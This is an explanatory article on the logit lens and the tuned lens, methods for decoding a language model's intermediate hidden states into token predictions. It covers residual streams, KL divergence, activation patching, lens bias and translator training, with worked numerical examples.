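# Logit-lens and tuned-lens decoding of intermediate layers in language models

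## How a transformer turns a hidden state into a next-token prediction

A language model takes in text and computes, for every item in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that the item comes next. The dominant design is the transformer, a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer takes a set of vectors (lists of numbers) and passes on a changed set, and the model normally makes its prediction only from the last layer's vectors. To see how a prediction forms, researchers can use tools called lenses to turn an earlier layer's vectors into a ranking of words too. The logit lens, from 2020, applies the model's own output step directly to those vectors, while the tuned lens, from 2023, applies a trained correction first. Both depend on the details of how the model ordinarily computes its prediction.

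### From text to vectors

A tokenizer cuts a prompt into tokens, the units of text that a model works with. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the prompt "The capital of France is" becomes five tokens, one per word. Some words take more than one token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside language models, reports that "Colosseum" takes four in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

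The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector it looks up in a learned table with one row per vocabulary item. In the largest GPT-2, the table has 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers, as nostalgebraist (2020) notes in *interpreting GPT*, the blog post that introduced the logit lens. At this stage, the vector at "is" encodes only the token's identity and its position in the sequence. Any text with "is" as its fifth token would produce the same vector, so the vector contains no information about France.

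The model keeps one vector per token position through every layer. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) arranges these vectors in a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. The paper's test model, Google's Gemma-3-4B-it, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers, so a five-token prompt fills 175 cells, counting the bottom row of embeddings.

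### What a layer does

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) transforms the information at each position separately.

Attention runs in parallel units, the heads. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

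$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$. The weights $a_{ij}$ sum to 1 and determine how much the head takes from each position; the learned matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it takes and in what form that arrives. The sum stops at $i$ because of causal masking: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones.

The MLP multiplies the vector at its own position by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common reading of this as a memory, in which the first matrix holds pattern detectors and every detector that fires adds its own stored vector from the second. A detector for "capital of France" could then add a vector that favours "Paris". (Real neurons are rarely that tidy. Most respond to several apparently unrelated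 inputs.)

In the France prompt, the vector at "is" starts with no information about France, and the MLP cannot bring any in from other positions, so at least one attention head has to move it there. The architecture doesn't determine whether the step from France to Paris happens at the "France" position, before the transfer, or at a later position afterwards, so finding out takes an experiment.

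A layer adds its output to the vector that came in. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update as

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the state that enters layer $l$, and $F_l(h_l)$ is everything that the layer's attention and MLP contribute. The notation is a little too compact, since attention also reads the states at earlier positions, and the MLP works on the vector after attention has added to it. If the first layer has the number 0, then $h_0$ is the embedding and the state after all $L$ layers is

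$$h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + \dots + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1})$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so the final state can lack information that an earlier state held. The paper reports hints that some heads and MLP neurons cancel information by writing the negative of what they read.

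### From the last vector to probabilities

After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then rescales and shifts each number by learned amounts. Llama 2 and other more recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both methods keep the vector's direction but remove its overall length, so doubling every number in the hidden state gives practically the same result.

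The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then turns the normalized vector into logits, one score per vocabulary token:

$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}(h_L)\, W_U$$

Every token has its own column in $W_U$, and its logit is the dot product of that column with the vector. (GPT-2 reuses its embedding table for this, turned on its side.) The softmax function converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

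Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 4 for "Paris", 2 for "Lyon" and 1 for "the". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these percentages. Only the differences between logits matter, so a logit of 12 at one layer need not mean the same as a logit of 12 at another.

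Since the unembedding is linear, Ferrando and colleagues can also write the logit of "Paris" as a sum of contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each MLP, if they treat the normalization's scaling factor as a constant. Adding only the contributions through layer 12 still gives a score for every token, and the logit lens uses these intermediate scores.

### Which position holds the answer

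The model performs this output step at every position, each time predicting the following token. This tends to confuse people who know language models only from chat windows. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, who expected one next-token prediction at the end of the input and were confused to find one at every position.

In the France prompt, the model turns the state at "capital" into a prediction of what follows "The capital", such as "of". It turns the state at "France" into a prediction of what follows "The capital of France", and the causal mask keeps the computation there from using the "is" that comes next. "Paris" is the right continuation only at "is", so studies of how an answer forms normally look at the last position of the prompt. Other positions may well hold information about Paris, but their final outputs are predictions of the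 tokens that come right after them.

Each run of the model produces one new token. To generate more text, the model appends that token to its input and runs again. If an answer takes several tokens, as "Colosseum" does in Llama, the last prompt position predicts only the first token, so many experiments use only single-token answers.

### Comparing two predictions

A lens gives a probability distribution for every layer, and researchers need a number for how far each one is from the model's final distribution. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens it is

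$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the average number of extra bits needed to encode draws from $P$ with a code built for $Q$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "Paris" and "Lyon". The final distribution $P$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and a middle layer's distribution $Q$ gives them 0.5 each. Then

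$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.763 - 0.232 = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

If the middle layer had given a probability of 0.1 to "Paris" and 0.9 to the wrong city, "Lyon", the divergence would be 2.54 bits. The divergence is large when $Q$ gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under $P$. Belrose and colleagues train the tuned lens by minimising this divergence, with the model's final distribution as $P$.

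The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the first example gives 0.74 bits instead of 0.53. KL divergence also violates the triangle inequality (the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route), so it is not a distance. nostalgebraist first described the distribution as jumping away from the input and then converging smoothly on the output. After a reader's comment, nostalgebraist acknowledged in an addendum that this picture was misleading, because KL values do not measure lengths along a path. A falling KL curve shows that the layers' distributions are getting closer to the final one by this measure, but it does not show how far the hidden state has travelled.

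### Probes and patching

Researchers checking a lens reading often use a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on hidden states to predict a chosen label. To find out whether a model represents a country's continent, one could collect hidden states from many prompts about countries, label each state with the right continent, train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. If the classifier does well on the held-out states, the continent is decodable from the hidden state, meaning that a specified method can recover it. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the unembedding matrix is a sort of linear probe, with the vocabulary's tokens as its classes.

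With enough training data, a probe may learn the task by itself, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. One way to check for this is to train the probe on a control task with randomized labels. If it also does well there, it is memorizing. A more serious problem is that even an excellent probe establishes only a correlation, since a vector may contain information that no later layer uses.

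Activation patching addresses this by intervening on hidden states. The experimenter saves a hidden state from a run on one prompt, then runs the model on a second prompt and overwrites a hidden state at the same layer with the saved one. All later layers recompute, and the experimenter compares the outputs with and without the patch, for instance by KL divergence. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When they patch in the layer-20 state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, it answers "Paris".

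A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the information may lie elsewhere or later components may have compensated for the loss. Ferrando and colleagues list this compensation among the known complications. They also warn against overwriting a state with zeros or noise, since that can create conditions that never occur in normal use.

Repeating the patch at every layer shows when information moves between positions. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it five worked examples of countries and capitals followed by "Russia", and replaced the hidden state at "Russia" with the one from the same prompt about Japan. Patching at layers up to 21 changed the answer to "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, the model still answered "Moscow", because the information it used had already moved to later positions. The experiment doesn't show whether that information was the country or its capital,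 since the patched hidden state could contain both.

### Layer numbers and relative depth

Papers number layers differently, so "layer 15" can refer to different hidden states. *interpreting GPT* numbers the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2 from 0 to 47, so its layer 15 means the output of the sixteenth layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) starts from 1 and writes $h^l$ for the state after layer $l$, so $h^{15}$ is the output of the fifteenth layer. Zahedi and colleagues reserve row 0 for the embedding, so their row 15 is also the output of the fifteenth layer. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) counts one state after each attention step and another after each MLP, so the output of the fifteenth layer is state 30, and state 15 is in the middle of the eighth layer.

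Belrose and colleagues use two indexing conventions in the same paper. In their prose, layer $l$ has already run when the model reaches $h_l$, but in their update equation it has not yet added its output. Confusing the two causes an off-by-one error, which is 3% of the depth of a 32-layer model and 8% of a 12-layer one. This error is worth ruling out before interpreting a one-layer difference between two papers.

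Differences in model size are a much bigger problem when comparing layer numbers. Layer 15 is 47% of the way through a 32-layer model, 19% through an 80-layer model, and 16% through GPT-3, which has 96 layers. Researchers therefore often report relative depth, a layer's number divided by the model's number of layers. Comparing models this way assumes that a deeper model spreads the same work over proportionally more layers. The transfer in Gemma-3-4B-it is complete at a relative depth of about 62%, which would correspond to layer 49 or 50 of an 80-layer model. The architecture doesn't guarantee that the transfer is complete there, and checking would require running the patches on that model.

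## The logit lens, which applies the output layer early

The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to any hidden state to get a score for every vocabulary token. This is possible because every hidden state has the same length as the final one. A comment under *interpreting GPT* (2020) points to a paper on BERT, an older Google model, that had introduced essentially the same technique a few months earlier.

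### Setting the later updates to zero

If $h_l$ is the state that enters layer $l$, the final state is $h_l$ plus everything that layer $l$ and the layers after it add. The model's logits are then

$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}\Big[h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big] W_U$$

The equation is exact for models with the common pre-LN design, in which each layer normalizes a copy of the vector as its input and leaves the running sum unnormalized. It does not hold in the post-LN design, where the model normalizes the sum itself after each addition. Belrose and colleagues left OPT-350M out of their comparisons for this reason.

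The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{Norm}[h_l]\, W_U$$

A softmax then gives probabilities, as usual. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes the lens as assuming, in effect, that the remaining layers contribute nothing. This is not literally true, since the model needs those layers. The lens is useful to the extent that the skipped layers would leave the ranking of tokens roughly unchanged.

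Suppose that for "The capital of France is", the sum through layer 12 gives "Lyon" a logit of 2 and "Paris" a logit of 1.5, and that the later layers add 0.5 to "Lyon" and 4 to "Paris" (ignoring normalization). The lens at layer 12 ranks "Lyon" first, which is correct for the partial sum it decodes, but the model's final logits favour "Paris" by 5.5 to 2.5.

Lincroft and colleagues explain the reading to newcomers as what the model would predict if it had to stop at that layer. They add that later layers may replace the top token, and that information the model uses in those layers may never appear as the top token.

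The method needs no training, so anyone with a model's weights can use it immediately. Researchers usually print a grid showing the top-ranked token at each layer and position. Implementations differ slightly. In the 2020 post, nostalgebraist normalized each state but skipped the learned rescaling and shift that normally follow, which the formula above includes.

### Why the unembedding can work on earlier states

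Training fits the unembedding only to final states, so applying it to earlier states could produce only noise. nostalgebraist gives an example of how the lens could fail, a model in which each layer first rotates the vector it receives. Rotation loses no information, but it changes which directions represent particular tokens.

In a model whose states have two numbers, the unembedding column for "Paris" might be (1, 0) and the one for "Lyon" (0, 1). The state (3, 1) then scores 3 for "Paris" and 1 for "Lyon". A quarter turn changes the state to (−1, 3), which scores −1 for "Paris" and 3 for "Lyon". If the middle layers used the rotated state and the last layer turned it back, the model's answer would still be "Paris", but the lens would show "Lyon" at every middle layer.

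*interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why real models might not do this. One is the residual connection: because a layer only adds to its input, keeping the same directions takes no effort, while rotating them requires the layer to learn the difference between the old vector and the rotated one. The other is weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the learned weights, which makes several small changes cheaper than a single big one. A change of size 1 in one layer costs 1, whereas ten changes of size 0.1 cost 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 altogether. (The penalty applies to weights and not to the updates themselves, so this is a tendency at best.)

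Belrose and colleagues tested a related idea, that each layer nudges the state towards a better prediction. To a first approximation, the loss (the penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability) changes over the remaining layers by

$$\sum_{j=l}^{L-1} \left\langle F_j(h_j),\ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j} \right\rangle$$

Each term is negative when a layer's update points against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In Pythia 6.9B, one of EleutherAI's research models, the cosine similarity between update and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer. The similarities never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but they were still far larger than chance would produce in a space with over eight million dimensions. The team also deleted layers one at a time. Only deleting the first did serious damage, which suggests that neighbouring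 layers hold much the same information in much the same form.

That is decent evidence for gradual refinement but weaker evidence for the lens, because a cosine of 0.05 leaves more than 99% of an update's squared length in other directions. A state could therefore improve and still become impossible to decode with the unembedding.

A different explanation concerns facts that a model retrieves before it needs them. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which discusses Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls it surprising that the raw unembedding works even somewhat on intermediate concepts. In its example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model already retrieves "basketball" at the "Jordan" position, where "basketball" is an unlikely next word. In other texts, "basketball" is the next word. If the model uses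 the same direction for the concept in both situations, the unembedding can detect it at "Jordan" too.

The review offers a hypothesis for why that direction lines up with the output token: many parts of the model have to agree on some direction for "basketball", and over many training steps the one aligned with the output keeps getting reinforced while the arbitrary alternatives cancel out. If it is right, a word in a lens reading need not be a guess about the next token, since "basketball" at "Jordan" would be a fact stored for later use.

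### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

For the main example in *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the 48-layer GPT-2 on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers gave shallow guesses, which were words of the right part of speech or register, and the layers after those gave better guesses. Not every position went through all three phases.

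After "an aut", the lens's guess changed from "oreceptor", which would complete the real word "autoreceptor", to the correct "oregressive" in later layers. But later guesses aren't always better, since after "model with 175" the guess changed from "million" to a comma, while the text continues with "billion".

A layer's top token alone understates how close the layer is to the final prediction. nostalgebraist also plotted how each layer ranked the model's final top token. In most cases, the middle layers had already narrowed the candidates drastically, though the leading ones were often still in the wrong order.

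Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, put numbers on the general trend in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. Over 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text, the lens's top token was the actual next token this often:

| State | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% |
| After layer 1 | 3.0% |
| After layer 3 | 3.9% |
| After layer 6 | 8.6% |
| After layer 8 | 17.0% |
| After layer 9 | 22.7% |
| After layer 10 | 29.5% |
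| After layer 12 | 39.0% |

(Balogh numbers the layers from 0; the table counts from 1.) The last figure is the model's own accuracy. Halfway through the layers, the lens reaches less than a quarter of that accuracy, and it passes half only after the ninth layer. This doesn't contradict the 2020 observation that the model has a decent guess by the middle layers, because Balogh used a smaller model and looked only at the top token, while nostalgebraist also looked at how high the model's final prediction ranked. Looking only at the top token places the prediction considerably later than looking at ranks does.

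### The input token that seemed to vanish

GPT-2 uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, so the lens applied to the embedding gives almost all the probability to the input token. By KL divergence from the final distribution, the state after the first layer already looked more like the output than the input. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from early layers that looked mostly like the input to late layers that looked mostly like the output. *interpreting GPT* speculated that GPT "thinks in predictive space", converting inputs into predictions immediately and then refining them.

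Much of that jump may come from using KL divergence to measure it. If a distribution puts nearly all its probability on the input token, it leaves almost none for the tokens that the final layer makes likely, so the KL divergence is very large. Any first layer that only spread that probability out would seem to bring the distribution much closer to the output.

At readers' suggestion, nostalgebraist compared the layers with the input instead and added the results to the post. There was still a jump, but it was much smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands among 50,257 tokens, which is low for a prediction but high for a token the model has supposedly discarded. Context also mattered, as the first, second and third commas in the same passage followed very different paths.

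The post's "plasma" example raises a similar problem. The prompt uses the phrase "when people say plasma" in a sentence about states of matter, then begins the same phrase again in a second sentence. GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" after the second "say", but in the lens the word ranks poorly until the very last layers, where it reaches the top. nostalgebraist found this surprising because the model only had to finish repeating a phrase verbatim.

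In the follow-up plots, the input token at the first "plasma" stayed strikingly readable through the later layers. nostalgebraist suggested that early layers might preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them. But "G" and "PT", the two pieces of the first "GPT" in the other passage, were not preserved nearly as well, which the suggestion doesn't explain.

Attention can fetch a word from an earlier position at any layer, so there are at least two possible explanations for why "plasma" appears late at "say". The model may have fetched the word only at the end, or it may have prepared the copy earlier in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode, and the lens alone can't show which happened.

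*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model completes Dickens's line about the best of times with "worst". Under the raw logit lens, the relevant contributions appear only in the model's final layers, 9 to 11, and everything earlier looks like noise. The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction, shows them six layers earlier in the same model, so their late onset under the raw lens was due to the reading method.

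### Models on which the lens fails

GPT-2 turned out to be a favourable case. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on other models, including EleutherAI's GPT-Neo family, and found that it extracted little of use from GPT-Neo. The proposed fix keeps the model's last layer and skips only the layers in between:

$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{ext}}(h_l) = \text{Norm}\big[h_l + F_{L-1}(h_l)\big]\, W_U$$

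In this variant, the last layer processes $h_l$ as if it were its normal input and adds its update to $h_l$ before the output step. If a model works in one set of directions for most of its layers and converts to the output's directions only at the very end, this variant includes the conversion. An edit to *interpreting GPT* reports that including the last layer "dramatically helps" with some models.

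Belrose and colleagues call the logit lens only partially successful. They ran GPT-Neo-2.7B on an excerpt from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, and the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32, even when it included the model's last layer. This is only one excerpt, but the bias measurements below show that the problem was not limited to it.

The variant also makes a reading harder to interpret. The last layer has its own attention and MLP, so a word that appears at layer 10 may owe its rank to how the last layer processes a state it never receives in normal use. The plain lens avoids this problem because it decodes only what is in the vector.

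The logit lens fails differently on BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the lens's top token is often the input token. For example, after "The capital of France is", the top token might be "is".

The opposite happened in GPT-2, where nostalgebraist saw the input token drop from the top almost immediately. The lens can't establish that BLOOM retains its input while GPT-2 discards it, because it shows only information that happens to line up with the unembedding. That information may be the next token in one model and the current token in another. It also varies between layers of the same model, so a change in the top token from one layer to the next may mean that a different kind of information now lines up with the unembedding. nostalgebraist's "predictive space" may fairly describe GPT-2's readings, but it doesn't apply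 to transformers in general.

### Bias, and why a trajectory is not a changing belief

Even where the readings look sensible, they can be off in a systematic way. Belrose and colleagues measured this as bias, in the statistical sense of a persistent error in one direction. (It has nothing to do with social prejudice.)

For each vocabulary token $v$, take the probability that the lens at layer $l$ gives it and average over all positions in a large dataset. Call this $\bar q_l(v)$, and let $\bar p(v)$ be the same average for the model's final output. The lens is unbiased at layer $l$ if the two averages agree for every token, and the size of the bias is

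$$D_{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \bar q_l)$$

Bias is different from inaccuracy. Suppose the final output gives "Paris" and "Lyon" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at one position and 0.1 and 0.9 at another, so each token averages 0.5. A lens that gives both tokens 0.5 at both positions is uninformative, but it has no bias because its averages are the same. A lens that gives "Paris" 0.1 and "Lyon" 0.9 at both positions matches the second position exactly but has a bias of 0.74 bits, because it favours "Lyon" regardless of the text.

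For GPT-Neo-2.7B, again with the last layer included, the logit lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the average final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ in size by a factor of 75, diverged by 0.0068 bits.

A bias of 4 to 5 bits means that, for tokens drawn from the model's own average output, the lens's average probability is typically too low by a factor of 16 to 32. The corresponding discrepancy between Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B is about half a percent, even though the smaller model is a much weaker predictor. The lens's bias therefore can't be explained just by early layers having less information, which makes predictions vaguer but doesn't necessarily shift them towards particular words.

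This matters for reading a lens trajectory as a change of mind. A rational believer's beliefs can change a great deal, but not in a predictable direction, because the expected value of tomorrow's belief is today's belief. A forecaster who knows that tonight's estimate of the chance of rain will be higher by morning, whatever the sky does, should raise it now. nostalgebraist introduced the lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each step, and a word that climbs from 1% to 60% over ten layers does look like evidence accumulating, but if the climb was predictable, it was not rational updating.

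A biased lens breaks this rule. Suppose the lens at layer 10 gives "the" an average probability of 1%, while the final output gives it 5% and "the" comes next 5% of the time. If someone sold tickets at the lens's prices, each worth a dollar if the next token is "the", a buyer would pay one cent per ticket on average and collect five. Belrose and colleagues use this sort of sure profit to argue that the logit lens's trajectory doesn't record a belief responding to evidence.

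In the example, the average probability of "the" would rise from 1% to 5% across the dataset regardless of what the layers had computed about any particular sentence. To show that a model had found evidence for a word, a researcher would at least have to show that its probability rose more than usual between those layers. Removing the bias wouldn't be enough to make the readings beliefs, as shown by the uninformative lens that gives 0.5 for both cities.

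The bias plausibly arises because the logit lens treats the later layers' contribution as zero. If those layers add roughly the same vector to every state, the lens is off by about that vector every time. The directions that encode a given piece of information can also drift from layer to layer. The tuned lens learns a correction for both problems.

Researchers still use the uncorrected logit lens, often with restrictions. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, limits its logit-lens analysis to the last ten layers, where words in Latin script are legible, because early readings can be poorly calibrated. It treats the readings as signs of what is decodable, not as direct evidence of what causes the output. This caution is sensible, but because the layers were chosen for their legibility, the analysis can't determine when those words first form.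 Late layers can also be unreliable. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias persisted until the very end of the network.

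## The tuned lens, a trained correction for each layer

The tuned lens keeps the logit lens's output step and puts a trained map in front of it, with separate parameters for each layer. Belrose and colleagues call this map a translator. It is an affine map, meaning that it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a vector. The documentation of the accompanying software, FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, describes a translator as a replacement for the model's remaining layers, so the hidden state goes through one affine map and then to the unembedding. The vector and the matrix correct different faults of the logit lens, so the method is easiest to explain in two steps.

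### A learned constant for the missing updates

The logit lens sets the later layers' updates to zero. This is a sensible guess only if the updates average about zero over many texts, and nothing in training makes them do so. If their average isn't close to zero, skipping those layers gives the output step a kind of input it never received in training.

The first correction is a learned vector $b_l$ for each layer:

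$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{debiased}}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(h_l + b_l)$$

An obvious candidate for $b_l$ is the average of the missing updates,

$$b_l \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big]$$

though training may settle on a different vector if that gives better predictions. Because $b_l$ is the same for every text, it can't contribute anything about France. It can only correct errors that the lens makes everywhere, such as giving "the" too little probability in text after text.

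### Directions that drift from layer to layer

A constant doesn't help if the same information points in different directions at different layers. Belrose and colleagues call this representational drift, and they looked for it in the covariance matrices of hidden states. A layer's covariance matrix has a row and a column for every number in the state, and each entry gives how strongly two of those numbers vary together across tokens. To compare the matrices $C$ and $C'$ of two layers, the team used a cosine similarity that ignores their overall size:

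$$\text{sim}(C, C') = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, C'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}'^2}}$$

In Pythia 12B, two outlier dimensions, meaning numbers in the state with extremely high variance, appear at layer 4 and dominate the raw similarities between layers from then on, obscuring a smooth drift. Once the team removed them, similarity fell steadily as the distance between layers grew. The covariance at the final layer also often differs sharply from that at the layers before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because the unembedding fits the final layer's directions.

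A single outlier can dominate this measure. In a made-up example, a model's states consist of 5,000 uncorrelated numbers, each with a variance of 1, until the variance of one number jumps to 10,000 at some layer. The similarity between a layer before the jump and one after it is about 0.02, although the other 4,999 numbers are distributed exactly as before. The similarity between two layers that both come after the jump is almost exactly 1, even if the other numbers have changed a great deal.

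Outlier dimensions can also distort the logit lens. Earlier research found that removing an outlier direction can drastically harm a model's performance. A layer before the outliers appear lacks input that the output step normally gets, so the logit lens may make it look like a worse predictor than it is.

Differences in covariance between layers are only indirect evidence of drift. They could arise because the later layer contains more information, with the old information still in its old directions. Covariance can also miss drift, since a rotation would leave it unchanged if all directions had the same variance. Stronger evidence comes from testing whether a learned change of directions recovers predictions, and whether a correction learned at one layer works at another.

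The second correction is therefore a learned matrix $A_l$, which maps the directions in use at layer $l$ to those that the output step expects. With it, the formula for the tuned lens is complete:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l) = \text{Norm}[A_l h_l + b_l]\, W_U$$

FAR and EleutherAI justify the affine form by noting that representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched" between layers. The matrix $A_l$ can undo rotation and stretching, and the vector $b_l$ can undo a shift. If $A_l$ is the identity matrix and $b_l$ is zero, the formula reduces to the plain logit lens.

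### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model has states of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, and ignore normalization. The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (−1, 0) for "the". For the prompt "The capital of France is", the final state is (4, 0), which gives logits of 4, 0 and −4. An early layer already holds the same content, but rotated by 90 degrees, as (0, 4).

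The logit lens applies the unembedding to (0, 4) directly and gets logits of 0, 4 and 0, so it reads "Rome". A translator can turn the state back first:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Reading | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
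| Early state, logit lens | 1.8% | 96.5% | 1.8% |
| Early state, after the translator | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |

Here the logit lens assigns a high probability to Rome, which misrepresents what the state contains. Someone who saw only these readings might conclude that the model first predicted Rome and later switched to the correct answer.

For this one prompt, adding a constant would also have worked, since (0, 4) + (4, −4) = (4, 0), but the same constant fails on a second prompt. Suppose that for "The capital of Italy is" the final state is (0, 4), and the early layer stores it as (−4, 0), rotated by the same quarter turn. The logit lens decodes this as "the", with 98.2% probability. Adding the constant gives (0, −4), which leaves "Rome" with less than 1%. The matrix gives (0, 4), which decodes as "Rome" with 96.5%, as in the final state.

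One matrix is enough because the early layer turns every state in the same way. If it turned states about France and states about Italy differently, no single matrix would be right for both.

### Matching the model and not the text

Training has to find $A_l$ and $b_l$ without anyone knowing how the layer stores its content. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues minimize the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution $p$ to the lens's distribution:

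$$\min_{A_l,\, b_l}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_l(h_l))\big]$$

In the example, the untranslated reading of the France prompt has a divergence of about 5.6 bits, and the right rotation reduces it to zero. The model's weights stay fixed during training. Because the target is the model's output, training needs only ordinary text, without labels.

Belrose and colleagues trained the translator to match the model's output, rather than the word that actually comes next in the text, so that training wouldn't push it to learn more than the model has. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". Training on the model's output pushes the translator to produce "Sydney" as well. If it were trained on the true word, it would be pushed to produce "Canberra", and could do so using facts learned from the training text that the model's state doesn't contain.

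In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained tuned lenses on the true next-token probabilities instead of the model's final output, and their experiment illustrates how much the choice of target matters. They gave six language models long sequences of letters from hidden Markov models, random processes whose next letter depends on a state that the letters reveal only indirectly. Because they had built the processes, they knew the exact probability of every next letter and could use those probabilities as the training target. For most combinations of model and process, the lens at an intermediate layer came closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output did.

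Balcells and colleagues conclude that the states contain predictive information that the outputs reflect only imperfectly. Some of the advantage may also come from the lens specializing in letter sequences, while the model's output step has to serve every kind of text. Their lenses don't measure what the model is about to predict. Papers that use the term "tuned lens" can differ on this point, so it helps to check each lens's training target before comparing them.

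Training a translator on the model's output doesn't push it to predict better than the model, but the translator can still arrive at the model's answer through a different computation. If an early state contains only "France" and "capital", a translator might learn to raise the probability of "Paris" whenever both are present, before any layer has retrieved the city. Ruling this out requires intervening on the model.

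### The training recipe and its cost

Every translator starts as the identity map, so the tuned lens starts out as the logit lens. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) points out a detail of the released code, which writes the translator as

$$x' = x + (W_l x + b_l)$$

so that $A_l = I + W_l$ and training starts from $W_l = 0$. The recipe also includes a small weight decay. In this form, decay pulls the translator towards the logit lens instead of towards a matrix of zeros, so it departs from the plain reading only where the data give it a reason to.

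Belrose and colleagues train the translators for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65.5 million tokens total. Where possible, they train on text from the validation set of the model's own pretraining data and evaluate on a separate slice. Training a full set of translators takes under an hour on one machine with eight Nvidia A40 GPUs. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same recipe for models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters. It keeps the same number of steps and tokens but starts with a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 1.0.

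Because the tuned lens keeps the model's own unembedding, it has far fewer parameters to train. For the largest GPT-2, each translator's matrix has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or 2.56 million, whereas a new unembedding for each layer would have 50,257 × 1,600, or about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding takes many more steps and larger batches, and often produces worse predictions. *L³* (2026), a paper on lookup layers for transformers, nevertheless trains a new normalization and unembedding for each layer. It makes 500 passes over about 4.2 million tokens, processing about 32 times as much text as the original tuned-lens recipe.

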